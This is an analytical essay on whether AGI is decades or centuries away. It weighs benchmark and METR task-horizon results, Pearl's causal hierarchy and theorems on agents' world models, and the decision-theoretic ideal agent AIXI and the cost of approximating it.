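A skeptical essay from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In November, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had cut the proof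 from 17.4 million lines of formal code to 76,000. Software can check each step of such a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the problem.

If the proof holds, an AI system has helped solve the problem that the LessWrong contributor of 2022 used to illustrate how unpredictable AGI was. The rate at which mathematicians solved conjectures in the past would also be a poor guide to how long future solutions will take. But proofs are among the easiest answers to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the training method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

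### Chollet's tests of efficient learning

François Chollet, who cited the no free lunch theorem against an intelligence explosion, argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. A developer with enough data can reach a high level of skill at almost any fixed task, so that skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule connecting each pair and apply it to a new grid. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified a score of 92.5%.

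ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People solved all 135 games without preparation, but the best model scored only 0.37% when the test came out in March 2026. These percentages reflect efficiency as well as completion. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1, where the human is the second best of ten first-time players. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions when this player needed 10 scores 1% on it. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%.

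Scores then rose quickly. The writer Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, the fairest basis for comparing models. That run cost about $26,000. With a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000 and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

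A test score can depend as much on the setup as on the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% when OpenAI kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. (OpenAI called this nearly fivefold rise a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as long as testers report them and the cost, but he objected to software built for the test itself. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

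Developers could also have trained recent models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

Even with these reservations, anyone who took the March scores as evidence of a barrier that would last decades was proved wrong within six months. It is harder to say how much progress toward AGI the later scores represent, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games test only a few skills. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 forum post, argues that benchmark scores can generally rank models but cannot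 measure how much better one is than another.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, tries to avoid this problem by measuring AI by how long tasks take people. Its testers record how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then run each model about eight times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It does not mean that the model works for that long, or that it can do half of all jobs of that length.

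The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' spending on computation.

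A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Extending a curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because faulty tasks can cause failures however good the model is. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of tasks a model can complete reliably.

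The newest models are hard to measure because METR needs tasks they fail at as well as tasks they complete, and it had too few tasks long enough for them to fail. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found another problem. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looks on METR's chart, while the later rise was both harder and faster.

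METR's tasks are unlike most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample, and that a program scores every task. The tasks also involve no other agents, and mistakes have lasting consequences in few of them.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

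### From benchmarks to real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their systems succeed at the work their researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the rate at which its agents succeeded unaided rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

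In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than forecasters had projected.

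Naam makes a good case against forecasts that put superintelligence a year away. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real-work tasks that agents can handle doubled every year, agents would close the gap in about five years, though they might still fall well short of AGI. Closing it would take a century only if each doubling took twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's success rates rose in seven months.

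Agents also do less well on problems that people have already worked hard to solve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain cost about $2,500 of human labour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two improved the result by about 1% and 1.5%, while the same amount spent on human labour would have improved it by about 4% at the estimated rate.

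If AI speeds up its own development, forecasts based on past rates of progress will be too slow. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating this and reported on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's score on an index of well-defined tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

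Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, asking for far more and better evidence. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers forecasters who shortened their timelines after the report. He thinks AI that fully automates AI research has a less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

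The measured effects on the wider economy have been small. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average and had no significant effect on earnings or hours. The study covered chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which could not carry out tasks lasting hours. The result is good evidence that those systems were far from doing most jobs, but weaker evidence about how long it will take to build one that can, because a system that needs constant checking may add little to output until it is reliable enough to leave alone.

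### Words heard by a child

By about age 12, a child has heard at most around 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child has heard.

Comparing a child with a large model is unfair in both directions. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for language. A large model learns facts about medicine, law and programming that no child knows. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on no more than 100 million words, reported in 2023 that the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests that included grammar. So models may learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears, though the entrants trained their models on the same text many times.

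*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a similar comparison for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is more than 2,500 times the experience of a human professional, even on the essay's generous assumption that the professional has practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar also did not adapt after training, and some top players suspected that their rivals had learned to beat it.

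Developers can sometimes tolerate this waste, because they train a model once and then copy it as often as they like. But a learner that needs thousands of times more examples than a person may never get enough where records are scarce, as with transcripts of psychotherapy or private negotiations.

The essay argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that AI systems have only frozen skills. The strongest evidence against the second claim is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. Its training was presumably very wasteful, but the trained system could learn some things efficiently. Nobody has shown that it could learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee does.

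We can't turn the data gap into a date without knowing how fast it is closing. If the data models need for the same result halved every year, a 100,000-fold gap would close in about 17 years, but if it halved every decade, closing the gap would take about 170 years. The essay predicts that the gap will outlast the next decade but doesn't claim it will last for centuries. It says the missing knowledge might come soon or take much longer than 100 years.

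### How likely these results were

How much this evidence should change the mind of someone who thought AGI was centuries away depends on her reasons. If she expected every ability to keep improving at the rate Hanson's experts reported, she should have thought the results on language, mathematics and ARC-AGI almost impossible this early. If she expected a long wait for a missing idea, the results should surprise her less, because she could have predicted that machines would do well on tasks with easily checked answers and poorly on tasks that need judgement or dependability. Even so, few people with this view predicted how much machines would achieve without the idea.

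Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that AGI is decades away, a 25% chance that it is centuries away because of a missing idea, and a 25% chance that it is centuries away because progress is slow and steady. As a rough guess, results like those up to November 2026 had a 40% chance of appearing by now if AGI is decades away. The chance is not higher because progress could easily have come later. If AGI is centuries away, the chance might be 25% if the reason is a missing idea and 2% if it is slow and steady progress. The average of those two is 13.5%, so the results were about three times as likely if AGI is decades away.

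Her probability for centuries then falls from 50% to about 25%, and nearly all of that depends on the view that an idea is missing. If she thinks that view predicted the results as well as "decades" did, her probability should fall only to about 34%. She should not apply the factor of three again for each benchmark, because ARC-AGI, METR's tasks and the mathematical proofs all reflect progress in the same few training methods.

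## Whether causal knowledge can be learned from data

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks that finding patterns in data is only curve fitting, and that a machine that does nothing else can't learn what would happen if it acted. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), he concluded that such machines "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", meaning human-level AI. Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics behind his argument, but people disagree about whether it applies to the systems being built.

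### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association:** what seeing one thing suggests about another. For example, is a shopper who buys toothpaste more likely to buy floss?
- **Intervention:** what happens if someone changes something. For example, what will happen to sales if the shop doubles the price?
- **Counterfactuals:** what would have happened if things had been different. For example, would my headache have gone away without the aspirin?

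Someone who can answer the questions at one level can also answer those below it, but usually not those above it.

Suppose a survey of 100 office workers finds that 40 exercise and sleep well, 10 exercise and sleep badly, 10 sleep well without exercising, and 40 do neither. A causal model describes what depends on what and predicts the effects of interventions. At least two causal models fit this survey perfectly. In one, exercise affects sleep. Half the workers exercise, and 80% of them sleep well, compared with 20% of those who don't exercise. In the other, sleep affects exercise by giving workers energy. Half the workers sleep well, and 80% of them exercise, compared with 20% of those who sleep badly.

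Now suppose the employer makes everyone exercise. If exercise affects sleep, 80% will sleep well. If sleep affects exercise, making people exercise won't change how they sleep, so 50% will still sleep well.

| | Exercise affects sleep | Sleep affects exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and sleep well | 40% | 40% |
| Sleep well, among those who choose to exercise | 80% | 80% |
| Sleep well, if everyone has to exercise | 80% | 50% |

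Surveying a million workers would not show which model is right, because both predict the same answers. The employer could instead run an experiment by making randomly chosen workers exercise and seeing whether 80% or 50% of them sleep well.

Even an experiment can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose it shows that 80% of people sleep well if they have to exercise and 20% if they aren't allowed to. Ann exercised and slept well. Would she have slept well without exercising? If 60% of people sleep well only if they exercise, 20% always sleep well and 20% never do, there is a 25% chance that she would have. If 80% sleep well only if they exercise and 20% only if they don't, there is no chance. The experiment would give the same results in both cases.

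### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that for almost every causal system, complete information at one level of the hierarchy leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost every" means that someone who chose a system's probabilities at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of choosing an exception. Neither more data from the same level nor more computation can answer those questions.

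By the theorem, a learner can't work out the effects of interventions from observations alone, with no assumptions about what produced them, but the theorem allows it to combine observations with causal knowledge from elsewhere. Suppose a larger survey finds the same proportions as before but also records that half the workers work days and half work nights. Among day workers, 90% exercise and 87.5% sleep well, compared with 10% and 12.5% of night workers. Within each group, those who exercise sleep no better than those who don't.

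If a researcher knows that working hours affect both habits and that nothing else does, she can average the two groups' chances of sleeping well. The result is 50%, so making everyone exercise would have no effect on sleep. She can reach this conclusion without an experiment, but she needs causal knowledge that isn't in the survey.

Unlike a lack of computing power, this obstacle would not shrink with time. If AGI had to learn everything from observation alone, the theorem would be a reason to think it impossible rather than centuries away. But people would face the same obstacle if they learned that way. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with objects, and that AI planners can learn them by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, on the second level.

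### Learning about experiments by reading

A language model starts by learning passively to predict text, but many texts report what happened when somebody intervened. A medical paper, for example, may explain that doctors chose patients at random, gave them a drug and compared them with other patients. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such results are still interventional data for someone who only reads about them.

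Critics have answered that language models just repeat the causal facts in their training data. A model trained on text about aspirin and headaches can tell people that aspirin helps, but this doesn't show that it could discover what a new drug does.

Lampinen's team tested whether a system could learn by imitation how to discover causes. They built small artificial worlds, each with five variables, A to E, and a different pattern of causes. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In these recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly.

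The researchers then let the network act in new worlds where D had a strong effect on E. The network found the effect through its own experiments and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the best ones than those of four simpler strategies, including two that relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen.

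This result shows that a system can learn how to discover causes even if it takes no actions during training. It is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the network could intervene during the test. The worlds were tiny, though, and the researchers designed them so that a few simple experiments would reveal everything the network needed.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had learned only by predicting text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the correct choice of object. After four examples involving only two of these features, it could solve problems involving the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

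Developers no longer rely on passive learning, because coding agents and reinforcement learning both let models act and observe the results. Pearl's argument therefore poorly describes how the leading systems now learn. These systems may still have acquired too little causal knowledge, but the hierarchy theorem can't prove it.

### Coping with changed conditions

Causal knowledge matters most under distribution shift, when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A system trained on the survey could predict sleep from exercise quite accurately until the employer made exercise compulsory. Pearl argued that systems need a causal model to cope with such changes.

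Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this claim by combining statistics with decision theory. They consider an agent that makes a single decision to get the highest expected utility. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines how good each option is.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no option is best whatever happens.
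- The agent chooses well after a wide range of changes to the environment, including random mixtures of changes. It knows which change has occurred but gets no further training.

They prove that in almost all such cases, an observer who knows the agent's utilities could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. This includes both the pattern of causes and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's utility.

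The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might bet on whether a worker will sleep well, winning 3 points for a correct bet on good sleep and 1 point for a correct bet on bad sleep.

1. The observer tells the agent that the worker has to exercise, and that there is also a chance of 1 − *q* that someone will keep the worker awake all night.
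2. Let *p* be the chance that a worker who has to exercise sleeps well if nobody interferes. The worker's overall chance of sleeping well is *qp*.
3. Betting on good sleep has an expected value of 3*qp*, and betting on bad sleep has an expected value of 1 − *qp*. The two are equal when *qp* = 1/4.
4. The observer raises *q* from zero and notes when the agent switches to betting on good sleep. If it switches at 31.25%, *p* is 80%. If it switches at 50%, *p* is 50%.

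A similar test for workers who aren't allowed to exercise gives a second probability. If the two probabilities differ, exercise affects sleep. Richens and Everitt extend this method to environments with many variables. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

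A skeptic can use the theorem to argue that a system without a causal model must fail after some changes in conditions. But the theorem also implies that any system that copes with all such changes has already learned a causal model, however its developers trained it, so they don't have to build in Pearl's causal tools separately. We can test whether a system has enough causal knowledge by measuring how well it copes when conditions change.

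No existing system copes with every change the theorem requires, so existing systems may have learned only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt also warn that training an agent to get good results won't give it a causal model if its data can't distinguish between the possible models. The theorem's restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment seems less important, because *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do.

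### Pursuing goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves another theorem, about agents that face new goals instead of changed conditions. It responds partly to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991, long before his forecast of 2300, that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit model of the world.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that these probabilities don't change, and that the agent can see its current state and eventually reach any other. They also assume that, for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

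Suppose a robot presses a button that sometimes opens a door. An observer asks it to bet on whether the door will open more than *r* times in 100 presses, and the robot has to commit to its bet with its first action. It should bet on more than *r* openings when *r* is low and on at most *r* when *r* is high. If it switches bets when *r* is about 70, its behaviour implies that the door opens about 70% of the time.

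By asking such questions about every state and action, the observer can recover a complete world model. If the true probability of a result is *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose an agent always achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate. If an event's true probability is 50%, the estimate recovered from the agent is off by at most 7.9 percentage points when the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and by at most 2.5 points when it can handle 1,001. An agent can therefore be quite unreliable and still have an accurate world model, if it can pursue long goals. Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from agents in a simulated environment with 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

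The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent doesn't need a world model because it only has to know which action is best. A world model in the theorem's sense may also lack some causal knowledge. For example, it can predict how actions change exercise and sleep over time without identifying which affects the other within a single step. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

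The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which is rarely true outside games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. LeCun can cite these results to support his view that AGI needs a model of the world. But they don't support his claim that language models can't learn one, because they apply to any agent that is good enough at achieving its goals.

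### Testing language models

Language models used to do very badly on formal tests of causal reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues told 17 models which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than chance. Extra training raised one model's score to about 95 out of 100, but the model had mostly learned the form of the questions. Its score fell to about 55 when the researchers reworded them and to about 68 when they changed the letters that stood for the variables.

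Models that write out their reasoning do better on this test. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found large gains for OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models. When they also divided each problem into stages, scores were almost three times those of conventional methods.

Counterfactual questions remained harder than questions about interventions. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues gave models short programs and asked what the output would have been with a different input, which required first working out a hidden value from the original output. Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40% less accurate on these questions than on questions about interventions, which don't require this step. Reinforcement learning on one type of program improved smaller models' performance on other types and on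 mathematical word problems, but training them to imitate a stronger model's answers made them worse at the word problems. This suggests the weakness depends at least partly on the training method.

Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find causes by experimenting. They adapted a task from child psychology in which some objects, called blickets, make a machine light up. Models usually succeeded when one blicket was enough but struggled when the machine needed two together. They also did worse as the number of objects grew. Adults have a similar bias, so this failure doesn't clearly distinguish the models from people.

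All these tests used models that developers have since replaced. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is more recent evidence that a model can learn what its actions do by trying them. But the games in that test respond immediately and follow fixed rules, while a manager who changes her prices may wait months for the result and never learn what caused it.

### Does the argument support long timelines?

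Pearl's argument rules out learning about interventions from observations alone, but it gives little support to long timelines. Developers already have other ways to train systems, and Pearl did not suggest the problem would take centuries to solve. He wrote in 2018 that giving machines causal reasoning would have been speculative twenty years earlier, but that researchers now had the mathematics to do it.

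The difficulty of learning how the world works gives skeptics a better argument. Richens and colleagues think it is extremely hard to train an agent that can handle a wide range of real tasks, because doing so is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. An agent that can't learn such a model in advance has to learn while working, and it can't learn faster than the results of its actions arrive. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however intelligent the researcher is, and twenty such trials in sequence would take a century.

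Having to wait for the results of trials could greatly slow an AGI's progress in medicine, but it is a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to take centuries. People have to wait for those results too, and they do their jobs with incomplete and often mistaken ideas about causes. A machine could match people without knowing the results of experiments that nobody has run.

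## The ideal agent of decision theory and the cost of approximating it

Someone who knows how the world works still has to decide what to do, and mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century working out what it means to decide well. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined their results with a theory of learning to define an ideal agent, which he later named AIXI. Some people conclude from this work that AGI is close, because researchers may only need a good approximation to a precisely defined goal. Others conclude that AGI is very far away, because the most direct approximations need enormous amounts of computation.

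### From preferences to expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for maximising expected utility. They considered a person choosing between lotteries with known odds, and made four assumptions about her preferences:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- In that case, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
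- If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both lotteries carry the same added chance of ending in C.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, even if she never calculates anything.

Leonard Savage removed the assumption of known odds in 1954. He considered actions whose outcomes depend on facts a person is unsure about, such as tomorrow's weather. If her preferences between actions meet a longer list of conditions, she acts as if she assigned probabilities to the possible facts and utilities to the outcomes.

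Abraham Wald proved a related result in statistics. A procedure, such as a rule for deciding from a trial whether a drug works, is admissible if no other procedure does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in some cases. Wald showed that under fairly general conditions every admissible procedure is Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian ones. A Bayesian procedure starts with probabilities for the possible truths, updates them on the data and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. So a statistician who refuses to use prior probabilities either acts roughly as if she had some or uses a method when another would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

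In the 1950s Richard Bellman wrote an equation for sequences of choices. It defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the situations that action might lead to. A planner can therefore work backwards from the end without comparing every complete plan.

An agent can satisfy all these conditions without being intelligent. Someone certain that the Moon is made of cheese can have coherent preferences, because the theorems allow almost any starting probabilities. They also don't provide a fast way to find the best action.

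### When to stop gathering information

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) used as a test a standard puzzle that shows how these ideas fit together. Gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other, with equal probability. Finding the gold earns a reward of 10, and finding the tiger brings a penalty of 100. Before opening a door, the player can listen for the tiger as often as she likes. Each attempt carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

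The table gives the expected utility of several plans if the game ends when she opens a door. She always opens the door that most of the sounds suggest is safe.

| Plan | Average number of listens | Chance of gold | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door at once | 0 | 50% | −45 |
| Listen once | 1 | 85% | −7.5 |
| Listen until one door is two ahead | 2.7 | 97.0% | 4.0 |
| Listen until one door is three ahead | 4.2 | 99.5% | 5.2 |
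| Listen until one door is four ahead | 5.7 | 99.9% | 4.2 |

She should stop when one door is three ahead. Beyond that, listening costs more than the extra safety is worth.

She can find this plan with Bellman's equation. When one door is two ahead, opening it is worth about 6.7. If she listens again, its lead has an 83% chance of growing to three, worth 9.4, and a 17% chance of falling to one, worth 6.2. The weighted average, minus the penalty for listening, is about 7.8, so she should listen.

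### Solomonoff's prior

The player could make these calculations because she knew the odds and the rules. An agent in an unfamiliar world knows neither. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed starting probabilities that such an agent could use:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here x is a string of data, |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every p that makes a universal computer print something beginning with x. M(x) is the chance that the computer would print x if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. After 0101010101, Solomonoff's method strongly favours 0 as the next digit, because a very short program prints "01" repeatedly and any program that breaks the pattern at that point is longer.

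The method learns extremely fast, measured in examples rather than computing time. Veness and colleagues give a bound for the version Hutter adapted for agents. If the shortest description of the agent's environment takes 1,000 bits, the expected total of the agent's squared prediction errors is at most 693, however long it runs. Over a million steps, that is a typical error of less than three percentage points.

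### How AIXI chooses

AIXI uses a form of Solomonoff's prior to predict and a form of Bellman's equation to choose. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice at step k in one line:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, m is the last step of the agent's life, and the braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. From right to left, the parts work as follows:

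- **The sum over q** covers every program that would have produced the agent's experience so far and would also produce the future it is considering, given its actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length. AIXI learns because programs that contradict its experience drop out.
- **The rewards in parentheses** are everything the agent would collect from now until the end of its life.
- **The alternating maximums and sums** look ahead through the future. The agent assumes that it will take the best action at each of its own turns, and it averages over what the environment might do in between.
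- **The arg max** selects the action that starts the best plan.

AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. It would listen for the tiger because doing so raises its expected reward later.

AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but it isn't the best agent in every environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes two worlds in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure, and the action that is rewarded in one world fails in the other. With no clue about which world it is in, no agent can do well in both.

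No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. It would have to determine which programs produce the agent's history, but some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method identifies them all. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that under the standard definition of AIXI, no procedure is guaranteed to settle on the agent's exact choices, even eventually, when its future is unlimited. This is partly because a procedure cannot always determine whether two actions are equally good. If the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and future value is defined slightly differently, there is a procedure that eventually settles on a choice, but nobody running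 it could tell when it had run long enough.

### The argument that only approximation remains

Hutter's argument for optimism starts from the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI does this as well as possible on average, so researchers now have an exact description of what they are trying to build. In 2003 he claimed to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he admitted they were highly complicated. In 2012 he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) of the AI problem and wrote that early approximations gave new hope for AGI.

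A precise definition answers the objection that nobody can say what general intelligence would be, but the remaining work could still be long. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, so perfect play was already a precise idea. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 84 years later, and nobody has computed perfect play yet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern engine. The report says that practical algorithms that scale have remained elusive.

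Hutter himself raised a more serious doubt in 2003. Evolution, which amounts to an enormous computation, may have produced shortcuts that are now stored in our genes. If human intelligence depends on those shortcuts, nobody could derive an efficient program for it from a short definition, and the important part of the work would remain to be done.

### The cost of the direct approach

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. Its user sets a maximum program length of *l* bits and a maximum computing time of *t* for each step. It works like this:

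1. Generate every possible proof up to some length, and keep the programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate the reward they will get.
2. Discard programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs for up to time *t*. Each one suggests an action and states how much reward it can guarantee.
4. Take the action suggested by the program that guarantees the most.

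By this standard, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. If AGI is possible and some AGI program has such a proof, AIXI*tl* would match that program with high enough limits.

But there can be 2^*l* programs to run, so each step takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*. With *l* = 100, 2^*l* is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each program gets a million operations, a data centre that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. And 100 bits is about twelve characters of text, far too little for a useful program. If computing power kept growing 3.55-fold a year, raising the limit on program length to a kilobyte without slowing each action would take more than 4,000 years. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program.

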